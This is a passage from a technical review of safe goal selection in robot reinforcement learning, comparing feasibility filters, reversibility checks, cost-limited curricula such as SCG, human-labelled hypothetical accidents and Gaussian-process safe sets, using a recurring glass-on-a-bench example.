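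The paper contains no experiments, but its worked example shows the difficulty. A user wants a robot to visit people during the day. The robot also visits them at night, when they are asleep, without penalty because the purpose did not mention nights. The user then adds an avoidance purpose worth −10. In a later trial, the robot visits a sleeping person and also recharges at night, which another purpose rewards with 1, for a total of −9.

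If utilities are added this way, enough small rewards could outweigh a serious harm. More than ten such bonuses in one trial would make the night visit worthwhile. Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a strict ordering, in which the robot must fully satisfy its safety desires before its other desires count. This ordering is the better choice for serious harms. Neither version would have prevented the first night visit, because nobody had yet told the robot that such visits were unwelcome.

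Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the idea by modifying LEXA, the agent with an explorer and an achiever. A user states a purpose aloud, such as learning to manipulate blue objects, and a language model picks the relevant objects from a list of those in view. The program starts the arm near one of the relevant objects and rewards the explorer for coming within 15 centimetres of one and for lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

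In a simulation with three cubes and two boxes, this agent did much better than LEXA on tasks with the chosen cube, including placing it in a box, which LEXA did not begin to learn. The agent did somewhat worse than LEXA on unrelated tasks. These results are averages over three training runs per purpose, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Less practice with unrelated objects probably means fewer accidents with them. But the language model judges relevance, and a relevant object can be fragile. If the purpose were to handle glassware, the program would start the arm beside a glass and reward it for lifting the glass, with no penalty for dropping it. LEXA's achiever also takes its goals from past images, and the modification does not remove images of broken glass from them.

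The newest system in this line, described in *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026), adds a way to refuse requests. It uses language models to clarify a spoken request, and the user decides when the robot has understood it. The models then turn the request into weighted target states and formulas for how urgently the robot should pursue each one. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 deliberately vague requests for three tasks, such as stacking cylinders by size, and they report valid behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot. If a request is beyond the robot's abilities, the system replies that the purpose is impossible for this robot. This check considers only ability, so it would not rule out pushing a glass off a bench, which most robot arms can do.

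### Goals the agent can reach

Several goal samplers include a similar check on ability. The most explicit is in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019). A network called the setter proposes goals, an agent called the solver attempts them, and a third network, the judge, predicts whether the solver will succeed. The judge learns from the solver's recent successes and failures.

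The setter S turns random numbers z and a target success probability f into a goal. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{validity}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p\big(S^{-1}(g+\xi,\, f)\big)\big] \quad \text{for goals } g \text{ that the solver has achieved}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feasibility}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(J(S(z,f)) - \sigma^{-1}(f)\big)^2\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coverage}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p\big(S(z,f)\big)\big]$$

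The validity loss makes the setter more likely to propose goals like those the solver has already achieved, whether or not it was attempting them. S⁻¹ runs the setter backwards from a goal to the random numbers that would produce it, and ξ is a little noise. The feasibility loss compares the judge's score J with the score that corresponds to the target probability f, where σ converts scores to probabilities. The coverage loss falls as the goals become more varied. Because f is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the solver practises at every level of difficulty, whereas Goal GAN targets a single band.

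At the bench, a single accident would make "glass on the floor" an achieved goal, and the validity loss would then make that goal more likely to be generated again. The feasibility loss would match it to whatever success rate the arm had reached.

The setter works well as a teaching method. In one test, the solver had to find or create colours in a simulated room by looking at and moving objects. Most colours the setter could express were impossible, and Racanière and colleagues didn't know which ones. Removing any of the three losses made performance substantially worse when the goal was a pair of adjacent colours, though some subsets of the losses were enough for single colours. The method matched the researchers' own implementation of Goal GAN on a simple task of moving to a location, and beat it on the colour tasks, where Goal GAN tended to choose goals that were too easy. Each result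 is an average of three runs.

Racanière and colleagues recognised that a reachable goal may not be worth reaching. They give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips, which they describe as challenging and novel but not particularly beneficial. To address this, they add a fourth loss that can be used when the designer has examples of the goals people want. Another network learns to tell the setter's goals from the wanted ones, and the setter learns to produce goals that are harder to tell apart from them.

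In the colour room, the wanted goals were pairs drawn from 12 bright colours. A solver trained only on those pairs learned nothing, because it almost never achieved one by chance. With the ordinary setter, the solver eventually learned to achieve them, and it learned much sooner when the setter had the fourth loss.

This loss pulls practice towards wanted goals without excluding others. The setter still balances it against the other three losses, so easier goals come up along the way. The solver trained with it also did no worse on random colour goals than the solver trained without it. That is good for general ability, but it means that an agent trained this way may still be able to reach goals that nobody wanted.

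Castanet and colleagues replace the validity loss with a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around most of its training examples. They train it on states the agent has reached, and the sampler favours goals inside the boundary. The model leaves a small share of its examples outside, so if the agent has broken a glass only once, and that state is far from the others, it might not count as valid at first. A few more such accidents would probably bring it inside the boundary, so the protection is weakest against the accidents that happen most often.

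### How a feasibility filter concentrates practice

The effect of discarding infeasible goals is clearest in the test that Florensa and colleagues ran with a simulated point in a space of up to six dimensions. The whole space was 10 units wide in every direction. The point could move within a strip 10 units long and 2 wide, and by only 0.3 units either way in each additional dimension. Florensa and colleagues give the feasible fraction at six dimensions as 0.00023. The stated widths alone give a much smaller number:

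$$0.2 \times \left(\frac{0.6}{10}\right)^4 \approx 0.0000026$$

The published figure may include goals just outside the region, if the point can get within the success tolerance of them. Widening the region by that tolerance on every side gives about 0.00022.

Adding dimensions reduced Goal GAN's coverage much less than it reduced coverage under uniform sampling. Coverage also fell for a version that trained the generator on every attempted goal, regardless of difficulty. An agent rewarded for getting closer to the goal performed perfectly, but only because moving in a straight line always reaches the goal in this space.

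The point had nothing to damage, but the numbers show how strongly a feasibility filter can concentrate practice. Suppose harmful goals made up 1% of the feasible region and the sampler drew goals uniformly. Over the whole space, it would propose a feasible harmful goal about once in 435,000 draws. With a perfect feasibility filter, it would propose one once in 100 draws. The filter multiplies the frequency of both harmful and useful goals by 1/0.00023, or about 4,300.

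### Feasible goals and harmful goals

Feasibility and harm are separate properties, so a goal can have either, both or neither.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible** | "Block at the left end." The filter keeps it, and practice is useful. | "Glass on the floor." The filter keeps it, and success does damage. |
| **Infeasible** | "Block inside the wall." The filter removes it. An attempt might jam the arm against the wall. | "Glass in pieces across the room." The filter removes it until the arm can throw. |

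The agent can't achieve an infeasible goal, so the only danger is in the attempt. Preventing those attempts still helps on a real robot, which can wear out its motors or hit something while trying to reach an impossible position. But the filter doesn't protect against the goals in the top right cell, which are harmful to achieve.

More goals also fall into that cell as the agent improves. Goal GAN's coverage of the branching maze, for example, rose from 0.014 to 0.98 over a hundred iterations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 goals in the maze were harmful, and the agent was equally good at harmful and harmless ones. If it attempted each harmful goal once, it would achieve 0.7 of them on average at the first iteration and 49 at the hundredth.

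A feasibility filter can therefore seem to make training safer early on, when the agent lacks the skill to do much deliberate damage, but stop doing so as the agent improves, even if the filter stays the same. A designer who lists the hazards at the start should include those the agent can't yet reach.

### Attempts the agent can undo

Reversibility comes closer to harm, because many kinds of damage are permanent. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted robots to practise without a person restoring the scene after every attempt. Their agent learns two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to its starting state. An attempt runs as follows:

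1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The program looks up the reset policy's Q-value, or predicted total reward, for that action. If resetting earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the probability of a successful reset.
3. If the value is below a threshold Q_min, the action doesn't happen and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
4. Otherwise the attempt continues until time runs out, and then the reset policy takes over.
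5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person restores the scene, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset.

Estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so the program trains several Q-functions, usually 20, and can abort if any of their estimates falls below the threshold. In one experiment, an agent with a single Q-function failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets.

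The main experiments used simulated robots that could get into situations they couldn't reverse. In the pusher task, an arm could knock a puck out of its own reach. In the cliff cheetah task, a running robot could go over a cliff. The standard method, used for comparison, restored the scene after every attempt.

| Task | Change | Effect on hard resets | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid world | Threshold raised from 0 to 0.4 | 78% fewer | No more steps needed |
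| Pusher | Reset policy instead of the standard method | Half as many | Slower, but the same final reward |
| Cliff cheetah | Reset policy instead of the standard method | About a tenth as many | Substantially higher final reward |
| Pusher | Threshold raised to 80 | 33% fewer | Nearly the same reward |
| Pusher | Four reset attempts allowed instead of one | 2.5 times fewer | Reward lower by less than 25% |

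These simulation results are strong, especially on the cliff, where caution also improved the final policy because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. The grid-world figure is a median over ten runs, and the others are medians over whichever of the five runs solved the task.

The method has one fixed task and doesn't choose goals, so it would have to be adapted for a goal curriculum. The simplest way would be to keep the early aborts during every attempt. A designer could also estimate the chance of getting back from each proposed goal and reject the goal if that chance is too low. This filter would catch "glass in pieces on the floor", a harmful goal that a feasibility filter lets through because it is feasible.

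Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset, so this method would not prevent the first accident. That may be good enough if one broken glass is acceptable and a hundred are not, but not if the accident could injure a person's hand.

The check also depends on which features define a successful reset. In the pusher task, the reset policy earned reward for moving the puck back towards its starting position. Under the same rule, a bench robot could break the glass, return its block and still pass the check. Because the reset uses the same narrow description as the goal, it misses the same side effects unless the designer includes the glass in the definition of the starting state.

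A reset check can miss other harms even when the robot observes the whole scene. If a robot arm strikes someone and returns to its starting position, and the person steps back to where they were standing, the scene looks the same as before even though the person is hurt. A robot can also search a bag and close it again, or enter a forbidden room and leave. On a computer, an agent that submits a false report can reload the page and return to an empty form, but the report has already been sent.

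The opposite error is to block harmless permanent changes, such as a kitchen robot slicing bread. In the grid world that Racanière and colleagues used alongside the colour room, the agent can't put down an object it has picked up or separate two objects it has combined. A strict reversibility rule would forbid every useful action there. Designers can lower the threshold for such tasks, but the rule then protects less against permanent harm.

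The set of actions that count as reversible also changes during training, since the reset policy improves and early aborts become less frequent. Eysenbach and colleagues intend this, because it lets the agent explore further as soon as it knows how to return. Suppose the floor is carpeted and the arm learns to pick up an unbroken glass from the floor. Knocking the glass off the bench then becomes acceptable whenever the glass is likely to survive the fall, and the arm may practise this often enough to break a few glasses.

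Another limitation Eysenbach and colleagues mention is that their method treats all hard resets as equally bad. They note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, although a person has to step in once to fix either. They suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty, which would mean estimating how bad each outcome is.

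## Filtering goals by their expected harm

The most direct filter estimates how much damage each goal is likely to cause and rejects goals above a limit. How well it works depends on where the estimate comes from. In a simulator, the program can measure harm by recording each time the robot enters a hazard. With a real robot, the program usually has to predict harm from examples, and its predictions are worst for unfamiliar goals, which many samplers select more often.

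### A cost limit for each goal

Koprulu and colleagues developed Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG) for the case where the program can measure cost. They modified CURROT, an earlier method that starts with easy goals and moves them gradually towards a target distribution φ, which describes the tasks the designer wants the agent to master. At each update, CURROT chooses the distribution ϱ of practice goals that solves

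$$\min_{\varrho}\; W_2(\varrho,\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_r(g) \ge \zeta \;\text{ whenever } \varrho(g)>0, \qquad W_2(\varrho,\varrho_+) \le \Delta$$

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. V_r(g) is the expected total reward for goal g under the current policy, and ζ is the lowest acceptable value. ϱ₊ is the distribution of goals on which the agent has recently done well, so the last constraint keeps new goals within a distance Δ of those. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes CURROT's good results partly to its focus on tasks at the performance threshold. CURROT therefore favours goals that the agent can only just manage, as a difficulty band does.

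SCG adds one constraint:

$$V_c(g) \le \tilde{D} \;\text{ whenever } \varrho(g)>0$$

V_c(g) is the expected total cost of attempting g. Because the limit applies to each goal separately, a dangerous goal can't pass by being averaged with safe ones. The program estimates V_r and V_c from recent attempts, which it keeps in two buffers, one for successful goals and one for the rest.

The algorithm that trains the policy has its own limit D on average cost. Koprulu and colleagues set D to 0 in every experiment, but set the sampler's limit D̃ to 0.25 in one environment and 1 in the others. The sampler could therefore choose goals on which the policy's average cost still exceeded D. This makes sense during training, because an agent learning to get around a hazard will sometimes fail.

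Together, the two constraints can also exclude goals that are harmful in themselves. In an invented example, suppose that breaking the glass costs 1, and that SCG requires a success rate of at least 60% and an expected cost of at most 0.25. An arm that achieves "glass on the floor" 60% of the time has an expected cost of at least 0.6, so no policy can satisfy both constraints. The cost limit alone would allow the goal while the arm succeeded less than a quarter of the time. If the cost limit D̃ were 1, the goal would pass even with both constraints, so the limit has to be set relative to the size of the costs.

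### The three phases of SCG

Early in training, an agent may have no goals that meet both constraints. SCG therefore looks for safe goals first:

1. **Safety.** The program counts a goal as successful if its cost is no higher than the median in the success buffer. It places bell-shaped clusters around the stored goals, with more weight on the cheaper ones. These clusters serve as ϱ₊ in the constrained problem, so the new goals that SCG chooses have to stay close to them. The clusters are wider around goals that are still too costly, which spreads the search away from those goals. This phase ends when the median cost falls to D̃.
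2. **Performance.** The program does the same with reward, keeping goals at or above the median until the median reaches ζ.
3. **Approach to the targets.** A goal now has to meet both thresholds to count as successful, and the program replaces the stored goals with ones closer to φ.

In some environments the emphasis shifts gradually, and reward already has a quarter of the weight by the end of the safety phase.

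### Constraint violation regret

Koprulu and colleagues measured safety during training by constraint violation regret, the total over training of expected cost in excess of the allowed threshold:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \varrho_l}\big[V_c^{\pi_l}(g)\big] - D \,\Big]_+$$

Here L is the number of attempts, and ϱ_l and π_l are the goal distribution and the policy at attempt l. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a safe attempt doesn't make up for unsafe ones. If three attempts have expected costs of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, the regret is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3.

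The average over goals is inside the brackets, so safe goals can still offset a dangerous one. This can't happen when D is 0, as it was in these experiments, because costs are never negative.

An agent that stands still may also have no regret, so a low regret figure means little without a success rate. Because the formula uses the goals the agent practises, a sampler can also keep regret low by choosing only easy goals.

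### Goals on the hazards

Koprulu and colleagues used three main simulated test environments. In safety-maze, a point starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach goals along the top row without entering a hazard zone. In safety-goal, a car with distance sensors does a similar task. In safety-push, the agent has to push a box to the goal in a layout with a dead end that can trap it. They trained each method with 10 random seeds in the maze and 5 in each of the other two environments.

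Every method used the same constrained learning algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which weighs cost against reward as described in the first section. Differences in the results therefore come from the choice of goals.

The most direct route from the bottom of the maze to the top row crosses the hazards. CURROT moved its goals along this route, so many of its early goals were in the hazard zone. These goals were close to the start and had high expected reward, and the agent could reach them only by entering the hazards. CURROT still ended with a safe and fully successful policy in the maze, but only after many violations.

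The maze results also cover the samplers from earlier sections. Violations accumulated fastest under ALP-GMM, which scores goals by learning progress, and under PLR, which favours tasks whose outcomes differ most from the agent's predictions. Goal GAN had the next fastest rate. Agents trained with these three samplers did not learn to reach the target goals.

These methods failed to reach the targets partly because of how the test was designed. They assume that the designer cares equally about the whole goal space, but the targets were all in the top row, so much of their practice was irrelevant. The regret figures are a fairer measure because they reflect violations during practice, though they might have been lower if the designer had first removed the hazard zone from the goal space.

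Training on the target goals from the start, with no curriculum, produced the fewest violations in the maze, but the agent did not learn reliably. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that it may have become too cautious to reach its goals. In other environments, the same approach had some of the highest regret. Using a curriculum can therefore be more or less dangerous than using none, depending on the layout and on how the curriculum picks goals.

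SCG was the only method to reach both zero cost and the highest success rate, measured by the median run, in all three environments. Among the methods that learned policies this safe and successful, it also had the lowest regret. Its final policies did well on individual goals, not just on average, except for some goals just above the hazards in safety-goal.

### Simpler ways to include cost

Koprulu and colleagues tested two simpler modifications of CURROT. The cost-only variant replaces the reward constraint with the cost constraint. The penalised-reward variant subtracts cost from reward and requires

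$$V_r(g) - V_c(g) \ge \zeta$$

which lets a high reward make up for harm. With ζ at 0.6, a goal with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3 passes just as easily as a goal with a reward of 0.6 and no cost.

The table compares both variants with SCG. It includes safety-passage, a fourth environment in which a car drives among pillars and hazards, also run with 5 seeds.

| Environment | Cost-only variant | Penalised-reward variant |
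|---|---|---|
| Safety-maze | Regret similar or lower, but success varied between runs | Regret similar or lower, with top median success but some failed runs |
| Safety-goal | Equally low regret, with similar but less reliable success | Equally low regret, but less stable learning |
| Safety-passage | Close in success, but failed in some runs | Similar success, but less reliable |
| Safety-push | Close in final success, but less safe in training and not always safe afterwards | Close in final success, but less safe in training and not always safe afterwards |

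Both are much better than ignoring expected harm. If a designer can add only one term to an existing sampler, either should prevent a lot of damage, but some training runs will probably still fail.

The cost-only variant still put goals on the hazards in safety-maze and safety-goal. This may be because an agent that stays away from such a goal incurs no cost, so the goal looks safe. The reward constraint would remove the goal, because the agent never reaches it.

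### Which parts of SCG matter

Koprulu and colleagues removed parts of SCG one at a time in safety-push. The version that started directly in the third phase still had a cost limit for each goal, but it had the highest regret, learned most slowly and did not reach the top success rate. A per-goal limit is therefore not enough if the agent has no safe goals to start from.

Removing only the safety phase raised regret slightly, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. Removing only the performance phase left regret as low as in the full method and slowed learning a little. A designer who wants a simpler system could drop the performance phase first.

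A stricter filter was not always safer. Halving D̃ from 1 to 0.5 lowered regret in some runs, but results varied much more between runs, and several final policies incurred costs on the target goals. Koprulu and colleagues don't explain this. The agent may have had too few goals near the hazards to learn how to get past them.

They also trained agents without a curriculum using three other constrained learning algorithms. All three had high regret and failed in several runs, so replacing PPO-Lagrangian with a different algorithm would not have solved the problem.

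### Why a ban by location is wrong

Forbidding all goals on hazards would exclude some that are useful early in training. SCG, like CURROT, places some goals inside the hazard zone. Each goal in these environments has a tolerance, the distance within which the agent succeeds. If the tolerance is large enough, the agent can reach a goal centred on a hazard while staying outside the hazard. Such goals are easy and let the agent start practising safely. SCG reduces the tolerances later, as the goals move up the safe right-hand side of the maze.

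At the bench, too, the arm can safely achieve a goal whose target point is unsafe. If the goal is "glass within 30 centimetres of this point" and the point is 5 centimetres past the edge of the bench, the arm can succeed by leaving the glass 20 centimetres inside the edge. A ban on goals beyond the edge would reject this goal but accept "block at the front corner", whose target is on the bench but dangerous to reach.

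A harm filter should therefore estimate the expected harm of attempting a goal, given the tolerance and the current policy, and it has to repeat the estimate as the policy changes. Pushing the glass over the edge would also satisfy the 30-centimetre goal, so the goal is acceptable only while the measured harm from the arm's attempts stays low.

### Limits of measured cost

Koprulu and colleagues point out that SCG doesn't guarantee a limit on total regret. They suggest combining it with a learning algorithm that guarantees safety. SCG also depends on the designer's choice of starting goals. If those are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find safe ones, and the agent incurs costs in each round.

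On a physical robot, the estimate of V_c would come from damage the robot had already done, so SCG, like a learned reset policy, could not prevent the first accident. The designer would need another source of information about harm to prevent it.

### Labelling imagined accidents

One alternative is to show people simulated accidents. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST. It works as follows:

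1. The program learns a model of how the environment responds to actions.
2. It uses the model to generate sequences of imagined behaviour.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the program generates new sequences until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. The agent plans its actions using the environment model and the predicted labels.

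The predictions become a reward:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{c} p(c)\, R_c$$

where c is the label, p(c) is its average predicted probability and R_c is a fixed reward for that label. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scores −0.1, so the agent would rather do nothing.

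The program looks for four kinds of behaviour sequence to label: those for which the networks' predictions differ, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike any labelled so far. The high-reward sequences reveal bad behaviour that the model wrongly rates highly. The low-reward sequences supply examples of danger, which ordinary practice rarely produces. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward sequences reduced performance more than leaving out any other kind.

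In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training but next to it during testing. ReQueST identified all the unsafe states without visiting any, and the final agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only for states they had visited. They identified no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

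This result is encouraging, but the test favoured ReQueST. The labels came from a program with access to the right answers. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the environment model by hand for this task and let ReQueST request labels for any position on the map. When they tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did the same as or worse than the comparison methods.

Learning an environment model can also be dangerous. In the racing game, Reddy and colleagues trained the model on random actions, which could break things on a real bench. They note that one model can serve many later tasks, so the training doesn't have to be repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random actions.

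*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried that with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off the edge. Other contractors spent 10 hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of an imagined sequence was. The agent had to collect three apples.

The agent collected two apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors. The ordinary learner collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Removing the contractors' falls from the training data did not significantly change the final agent's safety. This is good evidence that a model can learn to avoid an accident it has never seen, at least when the danger is as visible as a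 cliff edge.

Neither version of ReQueST chooses practice goals, but a designer could adapt the method to filter them. The designer would simulate an attempt at each proposed goal, predict the label for each step and reject the goal if any step looked unsafe, even if the goal state itself looked safe.

A written description of harm can partly make up for missing examples. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses training from records that contain no unsafe cases, and assumes that the designer can describe the safety rule in ordinary language. A bench designer can easily write "the glass must not fall", but language-model screens have often misjudged particular goals when applying a general rule.

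### Goals that are safe, unsafe or undecided

A filter can postpone its decision about a goal until it has more data. GoOSE, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), adds a safety check to any method that proposes points to visit. As *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes it, GoOSE visits a proposed point if it is safe. Otherwise it collects data at other points until it can classify the proposed one as safe or unsafe.

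Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extended GoOSE to robots whose movements are partly random. Their program measures harm at the places it visits and predicts it elsewhere with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. These produce an upper and a lower estimate of the harm at x:

$$u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad l(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

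where β sets the degree of caution. The pessimistic safe set contains the places where even the upper estimate is within the harm limit. The optimistic safe set contains those where at least the lower estimate is. There are then three cases:

- If the goal is in the pessimistic set, the robot may go there.
- If the goal is outside the optimistic set, the program rejects it.
- If the goal is only in the optimistic set, the robot takes measurements at safe places that could settle the question.

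Suppose the harm limit is 4, β is 2, and a goal has a predicted harm of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The upper and lower estimates are then 5 and 1, and the goal is undecided because the limit lies between them. If measurements nearby reduce the standard deviation to 0.4 without changing the prediction, the upper estimate falls to 3.8, which is below the limit, and the robot may pursue the goal.

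To account for random movement, Shinde and colleagues also require every place the robot might accidentally end up to be safe. In the grid version, the robot must also be able to return to its earlier safe set.

The method was compared with a version of GoOSE that assumes exact movement. In the first three tests, a simulated ground robot crossed terrain with hazards such as craters. In the last, a simulated arm had to push between objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them more than 18 degrees.

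| Test | GoOSE: reached goal, broke limit | Safe Stochastic Explorer: reached goal, broke limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | 35%, 65% | 100%, 0% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | 41.8%, 49.8% | 70.4%, 6.8% |
| Continuous terrain, β lowered when stuck | 48.2%, 51.3% | 88.5%, 9.9% |
| Arm among objects, 55 trials, β lowered when stuck | 36.4%, 50.9% | 81.8%, 3.6% |

GoOSE's poor results show how much a safety check can depend on its assumptions, in this case that the robot will go where it plans to. The robot often ended up somewhere else, so the check could fail even if its estimates of harm were good.

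The table also shows that caution can reduce success. On continuous terrain, lowering β whenever the robot ran out of safe places to explore raised success by 18 percentage points and violations by 3. When Shinde and colleagues assumed more randomness in the arm's movements, violations fell from 3.6% to zero and success fell to 76.4%. A designer who lets a filter relax when learning stalls should set a limit beforehand.

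Each robot in these tests had a single destination, so the tests don't show how the method would perform with thousands of changing practice goals. The method's computing time also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which would be a serious problem in long training runs.

Another way to handle undecided cases is to train on them. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) learns a strict and a loose boundary around the safe states, then generates training situations between the two. In simulations, this narrowed the gap between the boundaries much more effectively than adding random disturbances or random actions. Training on doubtful cases works well in a simulator, but on a physical bench the robot should take measurements from a safe distance instead.

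### Harm without warning signs

Several of these methods need danger to increase gradually, so that the agent can observe it before damage occurs. The Gaussian process assumes that harm changes smoothly from place to place. In the test with the arm, Shinde and colleagues added a cost for being close to an object because the tipping angle alone did not change regularly enough.

Rahtz and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Opening the gripper turns a safe state into an unsafe one almost instantly, so there are no nearly unsafe states for people to label. They suggest training the environment model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. At the bench, the glass's distance from the edge gives useful warning that it may fall, but a grip may slip without warning.

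People also have to recognise the harm. Rahtz and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for current practical tasks, but expect that future systems may cause harm that people can't see. A goal with a delayed effect, such as submitting a false report, could be hard to label even now because the screen may look normal.

### Why unfamiliar goals defeat the filter

The main problem with a learned harm model is that it is less accurate where it has few examples, which is where a sampler that favours novelty proposes goals.

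In an invented example, a harm model misjudges 2% of familiar goals and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 95% of goals are familiar, its overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%$$

If a novelty sampler makes half the goals unfamiliar, the error rate rises to 16%, even though the model hasn't changed. A designer who checked the filter on a random sample of past states would underestimate its error rate by a factor of almost five.

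In the navigation test, the comparison methods had no labels near the trap, and their models classified none of the trap's states as unsafe. If a novelty sampler had proposed those states as goals, a filter based on these models would have accepted them all.

Treating uncertain goals as unsafe reduces this risk, as pessimistic safe sets do, but the filter then rejects more goals as the sampler favors more novel ones, and learning may stall. This approach also requires accurate uncertainty estimates. Several neural networks trained on the same biased examples can all give the same wrong answer, and Reddy and colleagues note that their own uncertainty estimates were inaccurate early in training.

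### How a generator learns the filter's errors

The problem gets worse if the designer trains a goal generator on the goals the filter accepts. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 goals, 100 of which are harmful. The filter rejects 90 of the harmful goals and 45 of the harmless ones. Of the 865 accepted goals, 10 (1.2%) are harmful.

The designer now trains the generator to imitate the accepted goals. The effect of this retraining depends on what kind of errors the filter makes. If they are random, so that the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful goal, the harmful share falls to about 0.1% after the second round.

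If the errors are systematic, the filter accepts the same kinds of harmful goal every time, so the second round removes none of them. Suppose the sampler also gives these goals three times the weight of the others, because they are rare or of intermediate difficulty. Their share grows from 1.2% to 3.4%, 9.5% and 24% over three rounds. The filter rejects almost nothing, because the generator has stopped proposing the goals it would reject. A falling rejection rate could therefore mean either that the generator has become safer or that it has learned to exploit the filter.

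No published experiment appears to measure this effect in a goal curriculum, but Reddy and colleagues observed something similar. Early in the navigation task, their model had been trained on neutral states on the way to the goal and good states inside it. It wrongly predicted that states further in the same direction, past the goal, would be even better, so the search for high predicted reward selected them. ReQueST handled this well because the simulated user then labelled those states as neutral. A generator trained without new labels would have kept proposing them.

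AutoRT's screening had a milder version of the same problem, catching a smaller share of unsafe proposals when the proposing model had already been given the rules.

### Rejecting, down-weighting or retraining

A designer can use an estimate of harm in three ways. The simplest is to reject goals above a limit before the agent attempts them. This prevents every attempt at the rejected goals and doesn't change the relative frequency of the rest. The main drawback is that the agent gets no new experience of the rejected goals. If the filter rejects "block at the front corner" while the arm is clumsy, the data for that goal will still come from a clumsy arm months later. The program should therefore re-estimate the expected harm from time to time, using simulation or practice on similar goals.

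Rejecting goals can also waste proposals. A sampler that scores goals by disagreement between networks may keep proposing a rejected goal, because the disagreement persists if the agent never attempts the goal.

Down-weighting makes a suspect goal less likely to be chosen without excluding it. This suits goals that are mildly harmful or probably safe, since the agent continues to collect evidence about them. It is a poor defence against serious harm because the sampler's own preferences can partly cancel the reduction. Suppose a sampler scores each goal by one divided by the number of past visits, and the filter divides the score of "glass on the floor" by 10. If the arm has visited that goal 10 times and a safe goal 1,000 times, their scores are 0.01 and 0.001, so the harmful goal is still ten times as likely to be chosen as the safe one.

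Its advantage shrinks as the visits add up, but not to one tenth of the safe goal's frequency. If the sampler picks goals in proportion to their scores and the arm always succeeds, the ratio of visits approaches the square root of the weight:

$$\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

The arm would break the glass about a third as often as it reached the safe goal. To lower that ratio to one tenth, the designer would have to divide the score by 100.

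Retraining the generator wastes the fewest proposals, which matters when a large share would otherwise be harmful. It also carries the most risk, because it builds the filter's errors into the generator. SCG recalculates its whole goal distribution at every update, but it avoids much of this risk because it uses measured costs. If SCG underestimates the cost of a goal, the agent attempts it, the program records the damage, and the estimate rises. A learned harm model isn't corrected this way unless someone keeps adding labels.

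The three approaches work best together. The program can reject goals that could do serious damage, down-weight those whose harm is small or uncertain, and retrain the generator only on goals that have a recorded level of harm or a human label. The filter should stay in place after retraining. Some of the new labels should go to goals that the filter rates as safe and the generator proposes most often, because an undetected error there would do the most damage.

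## What a filter on goals leaves untouched

Suppose the bench robot had a filter that rejected every harmful goal the sampler proposed and no others. The arm could still break the glass on the way to an approved goal. It could also learn to break glasses on request, either from its own accidents or by generalising from the goals it had practised.

### Harm on the way to an approved goal

When the glass is in the arm's path to an approved goal such as "block at the front corner", the discount factor makes going straight through it more rewarding than going around. In a hypothetical case with γ = 0.99, a direct route of 20 steps earns 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and a detour of 40 steps earns 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

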